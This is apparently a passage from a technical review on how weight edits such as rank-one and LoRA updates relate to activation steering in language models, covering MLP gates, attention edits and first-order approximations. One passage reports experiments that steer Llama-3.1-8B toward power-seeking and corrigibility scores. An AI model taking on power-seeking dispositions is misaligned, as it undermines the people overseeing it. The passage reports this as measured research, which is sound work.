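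To test the role of A, Huang and colleagues measured how well its gates separate faithful tokens from corrupted ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful token scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average over layers and matrices was 0.754 for TOPL and 0.627 for ordinary fine-tuning. This supports reading A as a set of conditions when the adapters are trained with TOPL, but it is not very surprising, because TOPL trains them to help a classifier make this distinction.

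To test the role of B, they took the difference between the average representations of faithful and corrupted tokens, mapped it through B, and added the result to the hidden state with strength λ. As λ increased from negative to positive, factuality rose to a peak and then fell. The fine-tuned model responded much less. This shows that B contains useful steering directions. But the intervention adds the same vector to every token, so it doesn't test whether the gates matter during generation. A direct test would replace each gate with its average value and measure how much of the improvement remains.

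Two other training methods in the comparison had weak separation in A but could still show clear steering effects along B, so the two properties don't always occur together.

Huang and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of faithful to corrupted tokens in training made little difference, but training on faithful tokens alone worked much worse than training on a similar number of tokens of both kinds. Random labels substantially lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, as expected if the gates have to learn to distinguish faithful from corrupted tokens. Qwen3-8B still improved over the unmodified model with random labels, so some of its gain must have another source.

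### Edits before the nonlinearity

A rank-one edit to a layer's output has an effect proportional to its gate. An edit to the MLP's up-projection acts before the nonlinearity, so its effect can have a threshold instead. For example, a ReLU unit with row w and column c adds φ(w·x) c to the stream. Adding aᵀ to the row changes this to φ(w·x + a·x) c. If w·x is −3, the original unit adds nothing, and the edited unit contributes only when a·x exceeds 3.

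| Gate a·x | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple of c added by the edited row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Multiple of c added by an output edit with the same gate | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The edited row has no effect until the gate exceeds 3, so small positive gates and negative gates don't change the output. In the ROME example, the gates on ordinary keys were 0.16 and −0.12. A ReLU that first subtracted 0.2 would set both to zero and reduce the subject's gate to 0.8, and making the column 1.25 times as long would restore the full effect. A down-projection edit can't apply this kind of threshold, because its output is added to the residual stream without passing through a nonlinear function.

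Setting a threshold normally requires a bias, which many models lack. Oskin instead used the average input x̄ to the layer. The vector x̄/(x̄·x̄) has a dot product of about 1 with every input, so subtracting t times this vector from a unit's row lowers the unit's pre-activation by about t on every input. Oskin used this to build a circuit in which an attention head at layer 8 marks the token "did" by writing a random direction, and an MLP unit at layer 10 detects the mark and promotes "good". Where the head fires, "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3, while its rank elsewhere went from 1,751 to 1,816. The circuit raised the prediction loss on held-out text by 0.111 nats.

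In the gated MLPs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, a unit contributes φ(z) p c, where z and p are the dot products of x with the unit's rows of the gate projection and up-projection, respectively. Adding aᵀ to the up-projection row adds φ(z)(a·x) c to this contribution. The existing gate φ(z) scales the new gate a·x, so the edit does very little on inputs where φ(z) is near zero. Adding aᵀ to the gate projection row instead changes φ(z) to φ(z + a·x), which can switch the unit on or off.

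Llama and Qwen use SiLU, φ(z) = zσ(z), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold is therefore soft. If an edit raises z by 2, it changes φ(z) only from −0.01 to −0.07 when z starts at −6, but from 1.76 to 3.93 when z starts at 2. Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA*, split such a change exactly into two parts. When z becomes z′,

φ(z′) − φ(z) = σ(z′)(z′ − z) + (σ(z′) − σ(z)) z

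The first term is the change in the score z, multiplied by how open the unit is after the edit. The second comes from the change in how open the unit is, which Yuan and colleagues call selection. When z goes from −1 to 1, the terms are 1.46 and −0.46, which add up to a total change of 1. Yuan and colleagues use the formula to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning and conclude that two updates can be close as matrices and still select different units.

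Experiments by Ward and colleagues suggest that such edits matter in practice. When they removed their rank-one adapters one at a time, those on gate projections had the largest average effect on the model's output probabilities. This doesn't show that the adapters used thresholds, since a gate-projection edit can also make small changes to units that are already active. Query and key edits also act before a nonlinear function, the softmax.

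### Steering with a strength that depends on the activation

Activation interventions can have gates as well. Instead of adding a steering vector d with a fixed strength, a rule can compute the strength from the activation:

h → h + α(h) d

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLAS, which uses the simplest gate of this type, α(h) = q·h + β. CLAS takes d from a probe, usually trained on 200 prompts labelled for the concept. It then learns a separate vector q and number β for each block by training the model, with its own weights frozen, to predict ten example answers that show the desired behaviour. If q = 0, the strength in each block is fixed at β.

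The experiments compared CLAS with fixed-strength steering and with DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a logistic probe. The 11 tasks, each with 50 test prompts, included step-by-step arithmetic, translation, positive sentiment and refusal. The first three columns of results use the same steering vectors.

| Average accuracy (%) | Fixed strength | DSAS | CLAS | CLAS, random directions |
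| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 | 46.5 |

The benefit depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, CLAS raised accuracy from 42% to 76% on arithmetic and from 43% to 65% on translation. On positive sentiment it made almost no difference (87.5% against 86%), and on ornate style it did worse than a fixed strength (77% against 81.75%). A constant shift seems to be enough when every token should change the same way. Hsu and colleagues also used a variable strength to make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative.

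With random directions, fixed-strength steering reached only 32.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72.4% when CLAS learned the strength. Part of this gain may come from the extra parameters and the training rather than from the gate. CLAS learns separate parameters for each block by gradient descent, while the fixed method uses one strength for all blocks and finds it by trying a list of values.

CLAS also had a higher average score than rank-one LoRA across the ten tasks other than jailbreaking on three of the four models. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where LoRA reached 62.4% and CLAS 58.3%. LoRA had to learn both the direction it writes and its gate from the same ten examples, so these results are weak evidence of which method would do better with more data.

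Whether a variable-strength rule is also a weight edit depends on the formula for the strength. In the table, the rule acts directly on the output of a linear layer, h = Wx + b.

| Strength of d | Equivalent edit to the layer |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed α | b → b + αd |
| q·h + β, as in CLAS | W → W + d(qᵀW) and b → b + (q·b + β)d |
| Fixed above a threshold and zero below it, as in conditional activation steering (CAST) | none |
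| Logistic function of a probe's score, as in DSAS | none |

In the second row, ΔW is a rank-one edit with u = d and a = Wᵀq, so CLAS on a linear layer's output is equivalent to a rank-one weight edit plus a change of bias. Hsu and colleagues instead apply CLAS to the residual stream after each block, where the skip connection prevents it from being folded into the weights this way.

Huang and colleagues present conditional steering as a LoRA-like update, but the match is approximate. In their version, the steering strength is proportional to (c·h)², where c is the condition's direction, whereas a LoRA gate is proportional to c·h. The squared strength is the same for h and −h, so it can't reverse the steering, and the rule can't be folded into a linear layer.

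An engineer can still build a threshold rule into the weights by adding MLP units. Let s = κ(a·x − t), where t is the threshold and κ a large number. Two ReLU units that write along d with opposite signs contribute

(φ(s) − φ(s − 1)) d

The two units together output zero when a·x is below t and exactly d when it is above t + 1/κ, with a steep ramp in between, so they reproduce the threshold rule on every input outside the ramp. In a pre-norm model, the units receive the normalised stream, so the threshold has to apply to norm(h) instead of h.

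## Edits inside attention

The gate of an MLP edit depends only on the residual stream at the current token. An edit inside attention can also use earlier tokens. The head's output at position i is W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ = W_V xⱼ is the value at position j. The query and key matrices determine the shares Aᵢⱼ, which set how much the head takes from each position, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there.

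### Adding a constant to values, keys or queries

Adding the same vector c to every value changes the head's mixture to

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ + c

because the shares sum to one. Whatever the attention pattern, this has the same effect as adding c to the head's output, as Li and colleagues did to make a model more truthful.

Adding c to every key adds the same amount, qᵢ·c, to every token's score, so it cancels in the softmax, as noted earlier.

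Adding c to every query gives

(qᵢ + c)·kⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ + c·kⱼ

Here the extra term differs between tokens, so it multiplies the ratio of token j's attention share to token m's by exp(c·(kⱼ − kₘ)). Most models divide the scores by the square root of the head's width, which divides this exponent by the same number. As *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out for query biases, the extra term for each token depends only on that token's key.

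An example with two tokens shows all three cases. The current query is (1, 0), and the tokens' values are (4, 0) and (0, 4). In prompt A the keys are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and in prompt B they are swapped. Both tokens score 1 in both prompts, so each gets half the attention.

| Change | Shares in A | Output in A | Shares in B | Output in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 2) | 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 2) |
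| Add (1, 1) to the values | 0.5, 0.5 | (3, 3) | 0.5, 0.5 | (3, 3) |
| Add (2, 5) to the keys | 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 2) | 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 2) |
| Add (0, 1.1) to the queries | 0.75, 0.25 | (3, 1) | 0.25, 0.75 | (1, 3) |

The query constant shifts the output by (1, −1) in prompt A and by (−1, 1) in prompt B. The average shift is zero, so the best constant to add to the head's output instead is zero.

As a weight edit, each of these constants is a change to the bias of its projection. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested the effect of these biases in trained models by replacing them with random numbers between −5 and 5. RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, judged whether one sentence follows from another with 90.6% accuracy. Random key biases left its accuracy unchanged, but random query biases reduced it to 41.0% and random value biases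 to 31.8%. When they fine-tuned only the biases of BART-large, leaving out the key biases reduced the number of trainable parameters by 11% and made no significant difference to the model's summaries.

### When a key constant doesn't cancel

Most current language models rotate their keys and queries by position, but neither of those models does. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) writes the rotated score as kⱼ·Rⁱ⁻ʲqᵢ, where R is the rotation for one step. A constant c in the keys then adds c·Rⁱ⁻ʲqᵢ to the score, which depends on the distance i − j. Suppose R turns vectors by 90 degrees, the query is (1, 0) and c is (2, 0). The constant adds 2 to the current token's score and 0 to the previous token's, so the ratio of the current token's attention weight to the previous token's grows by a factor of e² (about 7.4).

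Real models rotate pairs of coordinates at different speeds. With the original settings and 64 pairs, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.0001. A constant added to the keys in the slowest pair therefore almost cancels in a short prompt, while one in the fastest pair changes which distances the head attends to most. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that even in the extreme case where every position has the same query and the same key, a head with rotation generally attends unevenly.

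A constant vector added to every key after the rotation still cancels in the softmax. A key bias is always added before the rotation, so it affects attention in the Pythia models, which have both biases and rotation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) writes out the term that the key bias adds to the attention score, and this term contains the rotations for both positions.

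This exception affects a result in *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025). *DISCO* proves that adding a vector z to the normalised input of attention is the same as adding W_Q z to the queries and W_V z to the values, because the key part W_K z cancels. The proof leaves out rotation, and the paper states that the arguments extend to rotation with minor modifications. But Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the models in its experiments, rotate the keys after computing them, so W_K z doesn't cancel and the equivalence is not exact.

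### Steering through queries or values

Torop and colleagues compared adding a constant to queries with adding one to values, the two kinds of constant that have an effect. For each attention head, they took the difference between the average query (or value) on examples with a behaviour and on examples without it, and added that difference at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the better method depended on the form of the test.

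| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | Query constant | Value constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice: correct | 72.0% | 84.4% | 79.0% |
| Free answers: true and informative | 46.1% | 65.8% | 83.1% |

Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering does well on multiple choice because the prompt contains the correct answer, and the head can attend to it more. When the model has to write an answer, the prompt may contain nothing useful to attend to. Gemma 2 showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference on multiple choice (86.8% against 86.0%).

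Value steering also did much better on free answers than steering the heads' outputs, which reached 67.1%. A constant added to a head's values passes through to the head's output unchanged, so output steering with the right vector could do anything value steering can. The gap must therefore come from how the two methods choose their vectors, heads and strengths.

Value constants also explain part of how a trained steering vector can work. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a vector that is added to the residual stream just before the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then added it to the input of one projection in that block at a time. One value projection was enough to match the vector's full effect on accuracy, while no single query or key projection made much difference. Through that value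 projection, the vector shifts the stream by a constant before the MLP, and a new vector they trained at that point reached the same accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, no single projection or head accounted for the effect. Testing one projection at a time can also miss effects that need several queries or keys to change together.

### Editing the value and output matrices

A rank-one edit to the value matrix, ΔW_V = u aᵀ, adds (a·xⱼ)u to the value of token j. The stream at position i then shifts by

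(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (a·xⱼ)) W_O u

The edit always adds the direction W_O u, and its strength is the attention-weighted average of the gate a·xⱼ over the tokens in view. If the gate is 4 on French words and 0 on English ones, the strength is 1 at an English token that places a quarter of its attention on French words. A gate in an MLP could respond to those French words only if an earlier attention layer had brought information about them to the current position.

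A rank-one edit to the output matrix, ΔW_O = u aᵀ, changes the head's output only along the direction u. If zᵢ is the head's mixture of values at position i, the edit shifts the output there by (a·zᵢ)u.

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head's values have 64. A value edit can depend on any direction in the stream, but it can write only in the 64 dimensions that the head's part of W_O produces. An output edit can write in any direction, but it can depend only on the information that W_V keeps.

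Fine-tuning usually makes edits of higher rank, but these can still act mostly along a few directions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) analyses a rank-64 LoRA update that reinforcement learning produced in Olmo-3-7B. At the start of the model's response, the effective number of directions the update wrote along averaged 1.56 for attention output projections and 1.62 for MLP down-projections. This number is 1 if the update writes along only one direction and 64 if it writes equally along all 64. The openings of responses may be unusually alike, so the number could be higher elsewhere.

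### Editing the query and key matrices

A rank-one edit to the query matrix, ΔW_Q = u aᵀ, adds (a·xᵢ)(u·kⱼ) to the current token i's attention score for token j. This is the same as adding the fixed vector u to the query, scaled by a gate a·xᵢ that depends on the current token. The same edit to the key matrix adds (qᵢ·u)(a·xⱼ), which cancels in the softmax only if the gate a·xⱼ is the same for every token that token i can attend to and the model doesn't rotate its keys.

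If either edit changes the shares from Aᵢⱼ to A′ᵢⱼ, the stream shifts by

W_O Σⱼ (A′ᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) vⱼ

The changes in the attention shares sum to zero, so with two tokens the shift is (A′ᵢ₁ − Aᵢ₁) W_O(v₁ − v₂), a multiple of the difference between the two values after W_O is applied. In a text about Paris and London, a query edit can make the head copy more from one city's tokens and less from the other's. The same edit generally shifts the residual stream in another direction in a text about cats and dogs, because the values are different.

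After a query or key edit, the head's mixture is still a weighted average of the values of the tokens it can attend to, so the edit can't make the head copy something that no token's value contains. The edit has no effect on the head's output at the first token of a text, because that token can attend only to itself.

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) examines when LoRA acts like steering by comparing rank-one updates on the two paths. It uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler function. In the most basic form, the head uses the scores directly as weights and computes W_O Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ.

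The theorem for the value and output matrices is that a rank-one update forces all shifts of the residual stream into one fixed direction, whatever the data. The derivation above gives the same result for ordinary attention, because editing these matrices doesn't change the attention pattern in the same layer. For the query and key matrices, the theorem is that the direction depends on the context. In the basic form, a query edit u aᵀ shifts the stream by

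(a·xᵢ) W_O Σⱼ (u·kⱼ)vⱼ

The sum weights each value in the prompt by how well its key matches u, so how closely the edit resembles steering depends on the prompts. If every prompt begins with the same instructions and only the instructions' keys match u, the sum is the same for every prompt and the edit shifts the residual stream along one direction.

In the experiments, updates to the value and output matrices produced exactly rank-one shifts, as they must algebraically. Query and key updates produced shifts spread over more directions and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. The paper also trained all the attention matrices together and then replayed the components of the update. Changes in routing contributed meaningfully, and the contributions of the routing and value-output paths were not additive.

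The reason is that the head multiplies the shares by the values. If an update changes the shares by δAᵢⱼ and the values by δvⱼ, the mixture changes by

Σⱼ δAᵢⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ δvⱼ + Σⱼ δAᵢⱼ δvⱼ

Only the full update produces the last term, which is the interaction between the attention and value changes. In prompt A, suppose a value edit adds 4u to the first token's value and nothing to the second's. The first token has half the attention, so this edit alone adds 2u to the output. If the query constant from the table raises that share to 0.75, the value edit adds 3u, and the extra u is the interaction. With softmax attention, the interaction is zero when the value change is the same for every token, because the δAᵢⱼ sum to zero over j.

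Linear attention lacks two properties of the softmax that matter here. First, softmax weights sum to one, but the weights in basic linear attention don't. A constant added to every value is therefore multiplied by the sum of the scores instead of passing through unchanged, and a constant c added to every key adds (qᵢ·c) Σⱼ vⱼ to the mixture instead of canceling. Second, the softmax saturates. If a token already has 99% of the attention, tripling its odds raises its share only to 99.7%, whereas in linear attention the effect of a query edit grows in proportion to its size. The finding that query and key updates need larger weight changes might therefore differ in an ordinary transformer.

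### Redirecting attention by accident

Adding a constant to the queries affects a layer only by changing how much its heads attend to each token, although the aim is usually to change a behaviour, such as how truthful the model is. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Don't Lose Focus* that this often moves attention away from the few tokens a task depends on. On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Strong steering moved some of this attention to the other tokens.

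Choosing a steering vector r with r·(kⱼ − kₘ) = 0 for every pair of tokens keeps the attention pattern the same, but also removes the whole effect of the steering. Even an approximate version, which removed only the directions accounting for 20% of the variance in the keys, eliminated most of the gain in truthfulness.

Luo and colleagues instead protect only the boundary between important and unimportant tokens, so attention can still move among the important ones. Their method, SKOP, runs the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and finds, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention. It subtracts the keys of the remaining tokens from the keys of these focus tokens and finds the main directions of the differences. It then projects those directions out of the steering vector in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the boundary most.

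| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrigibility, scored from 1 to 4 | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Power-seeking, scored from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 46.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| School mathematics | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Following instructions | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |

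SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's abilities. The projected vector is still the same for every input, so the improvement comes from a better constant vector, not a more flexible kind of edit. If the code adds the vector before any rotation, an engineer could store it as a query bias.

The losses under plain query steering are probably larger than a careful user would accept, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best on each task and then measured the damage. Torop and colleagues instead allowed at most 3% of answers to become incoherent in their tests of behaviours such as corrigibility. But SKOP also preserved the model's abilities better than plain query steering across the range of strengths that Luo and colleagues tried.

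The errors are consistent with the model overlooking parts of the prompt. One math question gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15, but the model with power-seeking steering answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 such questions, 11% of its answers wrongly claimed that information was missing, compared with 1% under SKOP. Accuracy was 53% with plain steering and 70% with SKOP, although the answers were about equally power-seeking.

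Query steering reduced retrieval accuracy more in long prompts. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked for a fact hidden in irrelevant text. Under query steering, the model found the fact 99.5% of the time in 1,000 tokens of text and 72.6% of the time in 16,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, it found the fact 88.2% of the time under SKOP and 97.8% of the time without steering.

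The softmax may explain this. Suppose the token containing the fact gets 100,000 times as much attention as each other token, and steering reduces this ratio to 20,000. With 1,000 other tokens, its share of attention falls from 99% to 95%, but with 16,000, it falls from 86% to 56%.

Luo and colleagues leave rotary position embeddings out of their derivation, although Llama 3.1 uses them. If the steering vector is added before the rotation, its effect on a token's score depends on the token's distance from the query as well as on its key. The vector can then shift attention between two keys at different distances, even if it would affect their scores equally at the same distance.

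## The first-order correspondence for small changes

For small enough edits, interaction terms like the one between attention shares and values have little effect. A first-order approximation drops them and keeps only the terms proportional to the edit's size. The combined effect of several edits is then the sum of their separate effects, which makes a weight edit easier to compare with an activation intervention.

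Adila and colleagues use this approximation to compare fine-tuning with steering at three places: before the MLP, at the MLP's output and after the whole block.

### Expanding a gated MLP

Let x be the MLP's normalised input, and let z = W_gate x, p = W_up x and m = φ(z) ⊙ p, so that the output is W_down m. If fine-tuning changes all three matrices, the output changes to first order by

W_down[φ′(z) ⊙ p ⊙ (ΔW_gate x) + φ(z) ⊙ (ΔW_up x)] + ΔW_down m

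where φ′ is the slope of φ. The terms in brackets are the changes in the units' activations, which the old down-projection then writes to the stream. The last term comes from the new down-projection acting on the old activations.

Suppose an active unit with a ReLU gate has z = 3, p = 2 and an output weight of 1, so it writes 6. Fine-tuning raises all three numbers by 0.1. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1, while the exact change is 3.1 × 2.1 × 1.1 − 6 = 1.161. With increases of 0.05, the formula gives 0.55 and the exact change is 0.565, so the error falls from 0.061 to 0.015. With increases of 1, the formula gives 11 and the exact change is 18.

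Steering before the MLP adds a vector δ to x and leaves the matrices alone. The output then changes to first order by

W_down[φ′(z) ⊙ p ⊙ (W_gate δ) + φ(z) ⊙ (W_up δ)]

The terms in brackets have the same form as before, but no term corresponds to ΔW_down m, because the effect of steering here passes entirely through the old down-projection. If W_down were zero, steering before the MLP would not change the MLP's output, while fine-tuning could still make that output nonzero.

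In a real model, some δ can often produce the missing term on a single input. The expression above is a square matrix J(x) times δ, so if J(x) is invertible, δ = J(x)⁻¹ΔW_down m produces it. But J(x) depends on which units are active and how strongly, so this δ is a complicated function of the input that a constant vector or a fixed linear rule generally can't reproduce.

### Steering after the MLP or after the block

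At the MLP's output, the model adds δ without multiplying it by a matrix. Setting δ to the whole fine-tuning expression, including ΔW_down m, therefore reproduces fine-tuning to first order. The same δ also works after the block, as with a constant vector.

The remaining difficulty is computing δ. A rule applied at the MLP's output can use only W_down m, which doesn't determine m, while a rule applied after the block can use the sum of W_down m and the stream h′ that entered the MLP. Fine-tuning therefore corresponds to a shift that varies with the input, which a practical method has to approximate with something simple.

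Adila and colleagues mostly use a small trained network for this, in every layer:

h → h + W₂φ(W₁h)

W₁ reduces the stream to r numbers and W₂ expands them again, with r = 8 in the main experiments. The function φ is either nonlinear or the identity. With the identity, the rule adds W₂W₁h, a sum of eight directions, each scaled by a number computed from h. This is like a LoRA update whose input is the stream after the block. Because the added vector depends on h, the results for this method are not evidence that a constant steering vector can replace fine-tuning.

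They also prove a theorem about how well a linear rule after the block can imitate one at the MLP's output. Put the MLP's outputs on a dataset into the columns of a matrix X, and the streams h′ from the same inputs into the columns of Y. A rule at the MLP's output adds A_p X, and a rule after the block adds A(X + Y). The smallest possible relative error is

min_A ‖A(X + Y) − A_p X‖² / ‖A_p X‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² sin²θᵢ / Σᵢ σᵢ²

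where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The singular value decomposition splits A_p X into separate patterns across the inputs, and σᵢ is the strength of pattern i. The angle θᵢ is between that pattern and the space spanned by the rows of X + Y. (The paper calls these principal angles, but its proof uses the angles defined here, which are generally different.) In words, the error is the share of the desired shift that a linear regression on the stream after the block can't predict.

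For example, suppose the stream is one-dimensional, the MLP outputs 1 on each of two inputs, and h′ is 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The streams after the block are then 2 and 0. No linear rule after the block can match a rule at the MLP's output that adds 1 on both inputs, because a linear rule must add 0 when the stream is 0. The closest one adds 1 and 0, which gives a relative error of one half. This matches the formula, since the patterns (1, 1) and (2, 0) are 45 degrees apart.

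The error is zero if the streams h′ and the MLP's outputs lie in two subspaces that share only the zero vector, because a projection can then recover the MLP's part from the sum. Adila and colleagues point out that this is uncommon, since one or both usually span the whole space. A linear steering rule applied after the block therefore cannot always reproduce the effect of a linear rule applied at the MLP's output.

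### Functions that only one method can reach

A further proposition shows that fine-tuning only the MLP's output matrix and steering with a linear rule after the block can reach different functions, however large the changes are.

A two-dimensional example with ReLU shows why. The original block computes x + ReLU(x), with ReLU applied to each entry of x. Fine-tuning can turn the block's function into x + W ReLU(x) for any matrix W, and steering can turn it into M(x + ReLU(x)) for any matrix M.

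Steering can swap the two entries of the output. For x = (0, −1), this changes the output from (0, −1) to (−1, 0). Fine-tuning can't change the output for this x, because ReLU(x) is zero.

Fine-tuning can set W to zero, so that the block returns x unchanged, but steering can't do this. For x = (1, 0) and x = (−1, 0), the original block's outputs are (2, 0) and (−1, 0). To return x, M would have to halve the first output and leave the second as it is. But the second output is a multiple of the first, so a linear M that halves one also halves the other.

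Using both methods gives Mx + MW ReLU(x). To reach a target Ax + B ReLU(x), set M = A and W = A⁻¹B, which works whenever A is invertible. (The paper's proof prints (A − I)⁻¹ in place of A⁻¹, which is a slip, because steering multiplies the whole output by A.)

### How close trained steering comes to fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues trained their rules on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1b, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The six tasks were yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), fill-in-the-blank sentences (Winogrande), science questions, two sets of mathematics problems, and nested lists of operations to evaluate (ListOps). The table gives the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning for three of the models. ReFT is an earlier method that also trains low-rank changes to activations.

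| Difference from full fine-tuning, in points | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1b | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering after the block, rank 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Steering after the block, rank 1 | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| One constant vector per layer | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |

The rank-8 rule trains about 0.04% of the parameters of these models, roughly a tenth as many as LoRA. The preprint reports a gap of 0.2 to 0.9 points from full fine-tuning, while the abstract of the ICML version gives 0.4% to 1.5%. Both gaps are small, and the full fine-tuning scores are uncertain because each comes from a single run, while the other scores are averages of five runs.

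LoRA did better than the method on Qwen3-4B, although the abstract describes the method as consistently better. On Gemma, LoRA's lower average comes entirely from ListOps, where it scored 12.2 points below full fine-tuning. Across the other five tasks, LoRA was slightly above full fine-tuning and steering was slightly below it. The comparison with ReFT is also hard to interpret, because ReFT intervened only on selected prompt tokens.

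On Llama-3.1-8B, a constant vector scored within a point of full fine-tuning on BoolQ, Winogrande, the science questions and ListOps, but 4.3 points below it on school mathematics. On BoolQ with Gemma, the constant vector reached 74.2% and full fine-tuning 83.3%. A rank-1 rule, which lets the vector's strength vary with the input, closed nearly the whole gap by reaching 83.1%. On Winogrande with Llama-3.2-1B, however, the constant vector beat the rank-1 rule, 57.6% to 52.0%.

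The rule also worked with other kinds of training. After instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B with a nonlinear rule won 11.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. With full fine-tuning it won 11.5%, a difference well within the standard error of about half a point.

Training steering and LoRA together brought smaller gains than the proposition might suggest. Early in training, the same errors drive both updates, and on Winogrande their outputs ended up along nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues therefore project LoRA's output directions out of W₂, so that steering's output must lie along other directions. This improved on plain joint training in seven of nine combinations of model and task. It beat every other method in three of the nine, by at most 0.6 points, and tied for best in two more. On Winogrande with Llama-3.2-1B, it reached 59.3%, while a larger LoRA update alone reached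 64.3%.

### From a weight change to a constant vector

The same linear approximation can produce a constant steering vector if someone removes its dependence on the input. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, do this for a single step of gradient descent. In a linear layer, a step on one training example with input xᵢ and output gradient gᵢ changes the matrix by −η gᵢxᵢᵀ, where η is the learning rate. On a new input x, the output therefore shifts by

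−η (xᵢ·x) gᵢ

The direction comes from the training example, and the dot product determines how strongly the example affects the new input. In a deeper network, a matrix takes the place of the dot product. One version of COLD-Steer replaces this matrix with 1 for every pair of inputs, which leaves a constant vector, the average of −ηgᵢ over the examples. Another version keeps the dependence on the input. It runs the model twice, once with its original weights and once with weights moved slightly along the gradient, and scales up the difference in activations.

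Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from trained LoRA adapters instead. They multiply an adapter's weight change by a strength s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. For a layer's hidden state h,

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s(x, 0) + remainder

If the adapter changes only the gated MLP, the derivative ∂h/∂s is the fine-tuning expression above, including the term ΔW_down m. This derivative varies with x, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts and use the average v as the steering vector. The average gives the smallest mean squared error of any constant vector, as it does for a single layer. For several behaviours, they compute one vector per adapter and take the weighted sum s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + ….

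This approximation has two sources of error. One is curvature, because the hidden state doesn't change in exact proportion to s. For one adapter, the remainder has a length of at most

½ s² Σᵢ max |∂²hᵢ/∂s²|

where the sum runs over the entries of h and the maximum over all strengths between 0 and s. The other is variation across inputs, because the derivative isn't the same for every prompt. Over M prompts,

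(1/M) Σₘ ‖∂h/∂s(xₘ, 0) − v‖² ≤ L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between any two inputs to the layer in the dataset, and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes as the input changes. Both bounds use worst cases, so the typical error may be much smaller.

The two errors behave differently as the edit gets weaker. In the earlier example, a unit squares its input and an adapter adds s to that input. Two prompts give inputs of 3 and 1, where the derivatives are 6 and 2, so the steering vector is their average, 4.

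| Strength s | Exact shifts | Constant shift | Error from curvature | Error from variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0601 and 0.0201 | 0.04 | 0.0001 on both | +0.02 and −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 and 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.01 on both | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| 2 | 16 and 8 | 8 | 4 on both | +4 and −4 |

At s = 0.01 the curvature error is negligible, but the variation error is still half as large as the constant shift. Weakening an edit shrinks the variation error and the constant shift by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A small weight edit is therefore approximately equal to an input-dependent shift, but it is close to a constant shift only if the derivative is similar across prompts.

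Kunda and colleagues try to reduce both errors with HeRD-Merging, a different way of combining the adapters. It adds a trained low-rank correction for each combination of behaviours, then adjusts the size of these corrections to keep curvature and variation low. It multiplies the corrections by the product of the strengths, so they vanish when only one behaviour is active.

### How much of the adapters' effect the vectors keep

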